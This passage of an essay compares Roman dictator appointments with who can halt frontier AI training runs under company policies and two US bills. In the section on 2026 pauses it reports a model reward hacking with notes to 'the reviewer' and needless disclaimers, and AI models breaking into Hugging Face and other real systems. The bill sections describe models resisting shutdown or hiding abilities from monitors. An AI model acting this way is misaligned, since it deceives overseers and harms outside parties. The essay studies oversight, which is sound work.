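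Suolahti doubts that the nomination was a joke. Pulcher had just lost a fleet, and tribunes were preparing to prosecute him for treason. Naming an inexperienced commander would not have helped him and might have lost him whatever support he had left. His colleague, Junius, was still able to command in Sicily for much of the year, so Suolahti thinks the senate may have wanted a dictator to hold elections, which would have kept Pulcher from running them. Pulcher would then have picked Glicia in the hope of friendly successors.

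Suolahti's hypothesis gives Pulcher a more believable motive than insolence, but it fits the official list less well. According to the list, the senior general Aulus Atilius Calatinus became dictator "in his [Glicia's] place", and Atilius's task was to fight the war. If Atilius was a replacement, Glicia was presumably meant to do the same job. Suolahti suggests that the two may have been dictators at the same time, but that would mean the list's compilers misunderstood their own records.

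Glicia was dictator long enough to enter the list but apparently never appointed a master of the horse. He then resigned under pressure. No source records who applied it or how. A dictator outranked everyone and the senate could only advise him, so perhaps the pressure was that no one would obey him. After his removal, the senate still could not choose his successor itself. Somebody had to name Atilius, and Suolahti thinks it was either Pulcher or Glicia. If so, the senate relied on one of the two men it distrusted to correct the mistake.

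The correction worked well in one respect, because it replaced an unqualified dictator with an experienced one. Atilius, the replacement, became the first dictator to lead an army outside Italy. But the correction did not cancel the original appointment. Glicia's name stayed on the official list because, as Devereaux puts it, the appointment was "valid, if ill-advised". He also kept some of the honours, and afterwards attended the games in the purple-bordered toga of a high magistrate. Nor could the correction recover any time Rome had lost in the meantime, although the sources do not show how much that was.

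Marcellus's case was different, because the augurs had ruled that his nomination was defective from the start. They did not rule on whether he was a good choice, just as the validity of Glicia's appointment was no evidence of his competence. A check on whether an official has followed the rules will not catch a foolish decision that follows them. Neither remedy would have helped much in 339 BC, when the dictator's main work was legislation that outlasted him. An appointment is easy to undo only before the appointee has used it, much as a false halt does little harm only if someone lifts it quickly.

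### 82 and 49 BC: dictators without a consul

Rome appointed no dictator between 202 and 82 BC, when Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title after winning a civil war. Sulla himself had caused the absence of consuls that year. One was dead and the other had fled to Sicily, so no consul was available to name a dictator. A similar shortage during the war with Hannibal had led to the improvised election of Fabius in 217 BC.

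The proper remedy was for an interrex to hold elections for new consuls. Sulla had the senate choose its oldest member, Lucius Valerius Flaccus, as interrex, and the senators assumed that elections would follow. Instead, Sulla had Flaccus propose a law making him dictator, and the assembly passed it. Sulla's army was killing thousands of his opponents when the law was proposed. Plutarch, whom Devereaux cites, says the senate once met within earshot of the slaughter of six thousand prisoners, and Devereaux wonders whether this was the meeting that chose Flaccus.

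Almost nothing about Sulla's appointment followed custom. An interrex had no authority to name a dictator or to propose such a law. The mandate to reform the constitution was new and had hardly any limits. Sulla could make laws without an assembly, the tribunes could not block him, and his term had no fixed end. Devereaux therefore regards his dictatorship as a new office with an old name. Wilson sees more continuity. He notes that Sulla carried out his notorious purges while still a proconsul, used the dictatorship mainly for reforms, and resigned when he thought he had finished. Both can be right, since Sulla may have imitated the old dictators' conduct while ignoring the way they were appointed. In either case, he needed his appointment to look legal, and an interrex with soldiers nearby could make it look legal as well as a consul could.

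Julius Caesar faced a similar problem in 49 BC. He had invaded Italy, and both consuls had left the country with his rival Pompey. The praetor Marcus Aemilius Lepidus was saying that a praetor could hold the consular elections instead. Cicero, who had not yet joined either side, wrote to his friend Atticus on 17 March that this was illegal. He said that under Rome's official books, people with lesser powers could not propose people with greater powers for election, and that no praetor had ever created consuls.

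Cicero wrote again on 25 March, expecting Caesar to ask the senate and the augurs for decrees that would let a praetor either hold the elections or name a dictator. He thought both would be unconstitutional, but added that if Sulla could arrange for an interrex to name him dictator, "why should not Caesar?" Cicero was an augur himself, and he expected Caesar's men to hurry him to Rome or harass him if he stayed away. In 327 BC the tribunes had accused the augurs of inventing a flaw to stop a nomination, whereas Cicero feared that Caesar would make them approve a plainly irregular one.

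Cicero's principle does not by itself explain the old rule. A consul also had less power than the dictator he named, so if nobody could create his own superior, no one in Rome could have appointed a dictator. But the principle applies to elections, and a consul's nomination was not an election. The better objection to a praetor naming a dictator outright was that custom gave this job to consuls. Sulla had already broken that custom, as Cicero's own remark concedes, so the lawyers were in a poor position to stop Caesar.

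Later that year Lepidus, a praetor, named Caesar dictator, as Cicero had feared. Devereaux describes the appointment as a law that Lepidus proposed. In his own history of the war, Caesar separates two steps, first a law about a dictator and then the naming by Lepidus, so the law probably authorised a praetor to perform the consul's part. Caesar says he resigned this first dictatorship after eleven days, having held elections that made him consul. In length and purpose it looks much like the old kind of dictatorship, unlike his later ones. In February 44 BC he became dictator for life, and a group of senators murdered him a month later. His deputy Mark Antony then carried a law that made it a capital crime to propose a dictator or to accept the office.

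### Why no dictator seized the state before Sulla

Devereaux finds no case among the roughly 85 dictatorships before Sulla's in which the dictator seized control of the state or took part in a major violent revolt. Wilson's reviewer reports that Wilson counted only one dictator in 66 cases who tried to stay in office beyond his mandate.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If each dictatorship had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending in a seizure of power, the chance of getting through all 85 safely would still have been about 43 per cent (0.99⁸⁵). With a 3 per cent chance each, it would have been about 8 per cent. The record therefore makes a high risk unlikely but does not rule out a risk that would be unacceptable today. The calculation also assumes that the cases were independent and that the early ones happened as described, and neither assumption is safe.

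Even if the true risk of a dictator keeping his power was close to zero, this would not show that nomination by one consul was the reason. Nearly all these dictators entered office in the same way, so there is no second group to compare them with. The obvious exception is Fabius, whom the people elected in 217 BC, and he gave up his power like the others. The consul's choice was also a poor filter, since it let through Glicia, and also Publilius when the senate wanted a dictator to restrain the consuls.

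Devereaux attributes the record to constraints on the dictator. The other magistrates stayed in office and could refuse to cooperate if he tried to overstay. The tribunes were outside his authority and could obstruct him. He could not change the constitution without an assembly's vote. His soldiers were citizens on a short campaign, so he would have had to persuade Roman voters to abolish their own rights. Six months also gave him little time to win the soldiers' personal loyalty.

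Wilson puts more weight on custom. According to his reviewer, he argues that dictators respected their mandates because each stood alone before the whole community and had no loyal army, although the reviewer thinks the point about armies is debatable. Díaz Fernández highlights the role of trust in Wilson's account. The senate and people trusted the consul to pick the man who was needed, the consul trusted that man, and everyone trusted him to resign, though no statute guaranteed any of this. This plausibly describes a working system, but it does not explain very well why the trust was justified. Devereaux's list helps explain why, because a dictator who broke his word would have found it hard to get anything done.

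The nomination rule probably helped somewhat, because an ambitious man could not name himself and needed a consul willing to take orders from him. Sulla and Caesar both bypassed this requirement, which suggests that it was at least inconvenient. But they could do so because their armies already controlled Rome. Rousseau made this point when he wrote that Rome's chains would be forged "not in Rome itself, but in her armies". Devereaux similarly notes that Sulla and Caesar marched on the city as consul and proconsul, before either became dictator.

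The reasons Rome had stopped using dictators in the meantime partly explain those armies. Wilson's reviewer says that proconsuls and similar officials took over the military work. Several could serve at once, each with his own task from the senate, which left at least one consul free to stay in Rome for elections. Díaz Fernández thinks the consuls' longer stays in Rome may have mattered even more than the senate's growing power. When the escaped gladiator Spartacus threatened the city in the 70s BC, apparently nobody called for a dictator. Devereaux adds that most of Rome's wars were by then far away, so it could usually respond to a defeat by sending another general with a larger army.

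Extending a consul's command, as Rome did in 327 BC so that Publilius could finish his siege, had become the normal way to run an empire. It avoided the trouble of midnight nominations, and no proconsul had a dictator's sweeping authority. But a proconsul could keep his army for years. Sulla had led the same soldiers for more than five years when he marched on Rome in 83 BC, and Caesar had commanded in Gaul continuously from 58 to 50 BC.

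## Who can stop a training run inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Roman custom settled who could name a dictator, but the leading AI companies have not publicly settled who can stop a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training on safety grounds in 2026, so someone at each company has that power, but neither has said who gave the order. Their published policies, and Google DeepMind's, do not expressly give any researcher, safety officer or board committee the right to halt a run alone.

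### Anthropic: two people must approve

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, review each report and make "the ultimate determination" on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They receive comments from staff but normally need nobody else's consent. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders whose job is to keep the company to its public mission.

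If both people must approve, either can stop a project by refusing, much as each consul could veto the other. Anthropic lists approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the officer's duties, which supports this reading. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and the chief executive may well be the officer's boss. Timing is a bigger limitation, because a run can start and finish between two Risk Reports. A veto that comes with the report is little help to someone who sees something alarming during a run.

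The board and the Trust must give explicit approval in one situation, when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world but wants to go ahead largely because its rivals would impose much the same risk without it. A company is likely to find this argument the most convenient, so it makes sense to require more approvals for it. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument has played "a major role". The directors could presumably also overrule or replace the chief executive under their ordinary powers, but they would first have to learn of the danger and meet.

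Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. None of this lets an employee stop a run. The reporting channel covers only breaches, and because the policy contains few fixed limits, a run could be dangerous without breaching it.

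Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will now delay if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other cases whenever it thinks fit.

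The company can therefore still stop a training run, but it has given up much of its duty to do so. The consuls of 431 BC had similar discretion and chose not to act.

### OpenAI: executives decide, but doubt can stop a run

At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group can ask for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but leadership makes the final decision.

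OpenAI's framework requires the company to have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level of capability in a dangerous field. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. A Critical finding is therefore a reason to delay a training run, although the executives who want the model also decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

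The board committee has clearer authority over releases than over training. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When Delaware's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms confirmed that the committee could halt a release. Neither statement mentions training or internal use.

In August 2026, OpenAI added a rule for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, and for tests of models that can use tools such as a web browser. Monitoring software watches for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the software pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical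 security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on. The envoys who waited for Fabius in 310 BC had no deadline after which they could treat his silence as an answer, whereas at OpenAI half an hour of doubt is enough to stop. Of both companies' published rules, this one comes closest to letting working staff halt a run without asking an executive.

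OpenAI names three teams but does not explain what happens if the security team wants to stop a run and the research team is sure the alarm is false, so it is still unclear who holds the power to stop it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an automatic pause 30 minutes after the alert, but in OpenAI's own account people have to do the pausing. The difference matters because a tired engineer working at night may find it easier to keep investigating than to stop an expensive run. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a model could keep running for about an hour after the first sign of a problem.

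These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### Google DeepMind: councils and no named person

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version made corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council responsible for approving response plans. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models by its own staff.

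None of these three versions named a person who could stop a run or set a deadline for a council to meet. If a council must agree first, this is joint authorisation, which carries the risk that a necessary halt won't happen. Google's executives can presumably act faster than the documents require, but no public case shows them doing so. When Anthropic disclosed its training pause at the end of August 2026, Nolan counted it as the second of the leading companies to reveal one, after OpenAI.

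### The runs that companies stopped in 2026

The earliest pause of the year became public only months later. In February, Anthropic's staff saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the practice tasks. This halt worked as engineers would hope, because it came early and little training was lost.

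In April Anthropic froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults and put them back only after fixing them. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. These were small-scale missed halts by reviewers who had the authority to act, so a company also needs to watch who may dismiss a warning.

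The larger pauses followed a series of break-ins that summer. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It let each job resume only after checking it. For two weeks it also paused RL training on the latest models it intended to deploy. In mid-August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

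OpenAI had another reason for caution. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the pause fits a rule OpenAI had already published. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So the company could have slowed down even without the break-in, although the incident evidently made the work more urgent.

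Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, most RL had resumed with new software that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The software can end a task without human approval, but it can't halt the whole run.

In the latest measure, announced on 30 November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the start moved from November to January and that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety work. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Postponing a run is easier than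 interrupting one, because nobody has to abandon work in progress or explain a sudden stop.

Companies have publicly stopped training for safety reasons, but all these measures were partial or temporary. As Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) put it, "neither is stopping". There is also no public record of a researcher, safety officer or board committee stopping a run against the wishes of the company's executives, which would be the real test of an independent power to halt.

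### Why a reactor operator does not have to ask

American nuclear plants give the power to shut down a reactor to the person at the controls. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its Regulatory Guide 1.33, endorsed an industry standard for running plants. The standard requires a plant's written rules to give the reactor operator both the responsibility and the authority to shut the reactor down if the operator judges its safety to be in jeopardy. The operator must also shut it down if readings pass the limits for automatic shutdown and the reactor keeps running.

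An incident at the Salem plant in New Jersey shows why. On 25 February 1983 the automatic system signalled a shutdown, but the circuit breakers that should have carried it out failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. According to the Commission's Generic Letter 83-28, the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because an operator had acted at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Waiting for a manager's approval could have been disastrous, but the lack of a careful review after the first shutdown had left a serious defect undetected. The Commission then asked plants to show that they analysed every unscheduled shutdown and established that it was safe to restart.

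One person can shut down a reactor alone, but restarting it takes more people. Under the Commission's regulations, a senior licensed operator must be present while the plant recovers from an unplanned shutdown. If the reactor was running when the shutdown system activated, the company must generally notify the Commission within four hours and send a written report within 60 days. If the reactor exceeded one of its formal safety limits, it must stay shut down until the Commission authorises a restart. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public, but only if a senior operator approves first.

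AI companies could copy much of this. A researcher could have the right to stop a run for a few hours, with a review the next morning and a second signature before the run resumed. A mistaken stop of that length would waste little. The weak point is the researcher's judgment. A reactor operator holds a licence, trains on a simulator and watches instruments with numerical limits. Nobody has agreed such limits for deception or reward hacking, so honest researchers would disagree about when to stop, and some would stop too often. This favours a short halt and a quick review, but it is a poor reason to deny researchers the power altogether, since executives also lack such instruments and hear about the problem later.

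### The company that stops pays for it

A company that halts its own run bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it. The company mainly risks losing customers to a rival with a better model, as Nolan also points out. Idle hardware is a smaller cost. In the earlier example of 16,000 chips at $2 an hour, six idle weeks would cost about $32 million. A cluster ten times as large would cost about $320 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares on 19 November.

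Anthropic justified its February rewrite by pointing to its rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. This could well be true of a long pause by a single company, but every company in the race, including the leader, can make the same argument at any time. Anthropic conceded in the same document that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

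The pauses of 2026 suggest that a company has some room to stop alone. In August, *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) suggested that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been listed when it paused. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing, so shareholders evidently did not make such a decision impossible. But Anthropic had just raised a record sum, and it chose the length and timing of the delay itself. Machiavelli thought such self-inflicted losses easier to bear. A six-week delay under those conditions reveals little about what the company would do if a safety problem took a year to solve.

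In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but accepts the need to slow down. Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on the beliefs of people who have built their careers and fortunes on the view that it can. They may be sincere, as the consuls of 431 BC may have been when they thought they could manage without a dictator, but outsiders have no way to enforce the promise.

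Many insiders want someone else to share the decision. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Senior people can already influence their own company's pace, so they presumably signed because they cannot control anyone else's. Proposals for companies to agree limits with each other exist for the same reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

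### Doubtful staff and outside evaluators

By November some employees doubted that a slower pace would be enough. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it would be safe to release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

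OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic is right about internal use, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The report cannot show what share of employees hold these views, because its sources were unnamed and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But if "many" is accurate, a good number of the people closest to these models want something they have no formal power to order.

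Six days later Anthropic acted on release as well as training, pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause addresses the employees' doubts about release but not the worry about internal use.

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the reports they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,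 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of that evidence, much as Romans had to trust the augurs in 327 BC.

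Neither company has announced that its evaluators may halt a run. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to stop an activity, but no such agency backs METR. Its staff could warn Anthropic's leaders and, subject to redaction, the public about a dangerous run, but someone at Anthropic would still have to order the halt.

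## Two US bills that give the order to one cabinet secretary

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let someone outside a company order a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Secretary of Commerce could stop a frontier developer from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a model had misbehaved. Each secretary would have to consult other officials but could act over their objections. This single-point authorisation is closer to a consul's power to name a dictator than anything in the companies' published policies.

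### Why the bills came in July, and where they stand

The bills came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In another report posted by his office, Lieu argued that the government needed "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

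The break-in explains the timing of the bills better than their content. The printed text of the AI Kill Switch Act has a drafting date of 13 July, so Lieu and Moran had probably settled most of it before they heard about the break-in. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took much of their bill from a longer discussion draft that was about seven weeks old.

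Congress has passed neither bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent that bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September, and hoped to add rules on containing models. By mid-September this looked unlikely. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. None of the eleven AI bills counted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor.

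The chair of the House energy committee said that month that the FRONTIER Act would not advance (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of both bills will have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate that Democrats control. The new committee chairs may be friendlier to the bills, but Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes. The July texts remain useful because they cover in detail many questions that the companies' policies leave open.

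### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Secretary to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Property damage does not include a fall in share prices.

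The incident must also involve one of a few behaviours. The model might help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

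The bill quantifies the harm but not its probability. Two secretaries reading the text honestly could disagree about whether a 2 per cent chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is "material" or remote.

The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary's power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present even if the harm is not. Read literally, this covers a model that exists today and might cause a disaster next year. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, and that courts try to give every word in a statute some effect. That is a good argument, but the company could not normally make it to a judge until the Secretary had issued a final order.

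The power covers only a "frontier model", which the bill defines as a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because of the past tense, the power may not cover a new run, which could spend weeks below that number. Other parts of the bill suggest that the drafters meant to cover unfinished runs. The bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated" such training, and a power to suspend a model's development would be odd if it applied only to finished models. But a company could still argue that its unfinished run is not covered. The problem does not arise when a company continues training an existing large model, because the total includes the original run.

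Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a dangerous model may never reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Officials can raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, although the bill requires them to take efficiency gains into account.

Within these limits, the Secretary can order a company to suspend all or part of its work on a model. For example, the Secretary could bar most staff from a model while letting safety testers use it, or allow training to continue only if the company adds a particular safeguard.

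Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any model that the company makes by modifying the original, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs or parameters. The company therefore cannot avoid the order by training a halted checkpoint further and calling the result a new run. The order also binds the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and helps them continue.

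Each order must set out the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the danger. This is a little like a dictator's mandate, since the official defines the end of the emergency when declaring it. But a dictator generally decided for himself when that end had come, while the Secretary must lift the order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed. If a company asks for the order to be lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

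### Forty-five days without a court

The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the order takes effect when the company receives it. Normally the Secretary must first give the company a chance to respond and to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait, but must then promptly offer the company a chance to fix the problem.

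A provisional order lasts for 45 days at most. A company that receives one on 1 March has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on 15 April. A company that asks earlier may be able to resume sooner, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision. If the decision came on 10 March, the company could resume on 17 March unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then.

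At the hearing the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" and let the company see the information behind the order. These are real protections, but the Secretary also picks the officer who conducts the hearing, so the company is asking the department that stopped it to find its own order wrong.

A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, its staff must also apply them and attach the results. The order lasts for up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

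The bill bars every court from suspending or reviewing a provisional order until a final order exists, except when the company claims that the law is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge decides whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, which is easier for the government to show than that it was right. Either side can appeal.

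If the Secretary never issues a final order, the bar never lifts, so a secretary with a weak case could stop a run for 45 days, let the order lapse and avoid defending it before a judge. Under the bill, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Congressional committees must also receive a copy of every order within three days. But the Secretary only has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might never hear about a provisional order that lapsed.

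A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Ignoring a single provisional order for the full 45 days could cost $450 million, which a very rich company might be tempted to pay. The criminal penalties are harder to treat as a business expense. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison, so an engineer told to keep the chips running would have a strong reason to refuse.

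### The Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Homeland Security Secretary to make rules for companies to follow well before any emergency. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off all its users or particular ones, and shut it down. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend government networks and essential services. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent duty. Stopping thousands of copies of a model inside customers' systems takes more preparation than cancelling a training job.

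TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem that businesses that depend on a model could suddenly lose it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and gentler measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

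The Secretary can give an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident can qualify without causing harm if a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct also qualifies if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the event must already have happened.

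The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and without an exception like this, every successful safety test would be an incident. Strangely, the sponsors left some doubt about whether the definition covers the Hugging Face break-in, which made their bill famous but began in an internal test. The government could argue that the models left the test when they entered another company's systems. This is probably the better reading, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

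Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's parameters and activity records, tell users, as far as it can, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General can sue a company that disobeys, but nobody has an express duty to find out whether it has. The Kill Switch Act is clearly better on this point, because a company could claim to have stopped and continue on another cluster. The Act also sets a higher civil penalty for breaking an order, up to $20 million a day after notice and the chance of a hearing, though it creates no new crime.

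The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and the bill does not prevent the judges from suspending the order before they rule.

The Kill Switch Act is weakest on how a shutdown ends. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no duty to lift it or to state what would justify lifting it. A company that needed 90 days to repair its model would miss both deadlines before it had anything new to show. After that, it could only ask the Secretary to lift the order. A court might find an endless shutdown disproportionate, since the bill requires the action to fit "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the company would have had to go to court before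 it finished the repair. The FRONTIER Act is much more carefully drafted on this point.

### Why the Kill Switch Act appears not to reach training

The Kill Switch Act lists what the Secretary may order: stopping inference (running a model to produce output), ending or suspending access, and shutting the system down. It does not mention training. The list follows the words "may include", so a secretary could argue that it only gives examples, and that stopping a run is sometimes the proportionate response. This argument is not very strong, because courts often read general words in light of the examples beside them, and all of these concern a system in operation. The bill also calls its graduated measures a "deployment-corrections framework".

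An order to stop all inference would also stop reinforcement learning, if "inference" has its ordinary technical meaning, because the model must run to produce its attempts at each task. It would not stop pretraining, which works from existing data. A secretary could therefore halt the later part of a training run, perhaps without intending to, but would have no clear power over the earlier part.

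The bill's thresholds create another gap. It covers systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that sell such technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model can qualify if its developer already has a large business selling other models. A laboratory that trained an equally dangerous model but sold nothing would be outside the bill, though still within the FRONTIER Act, which has no revenue test for its emergency power.

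### One dangerous run under both bills

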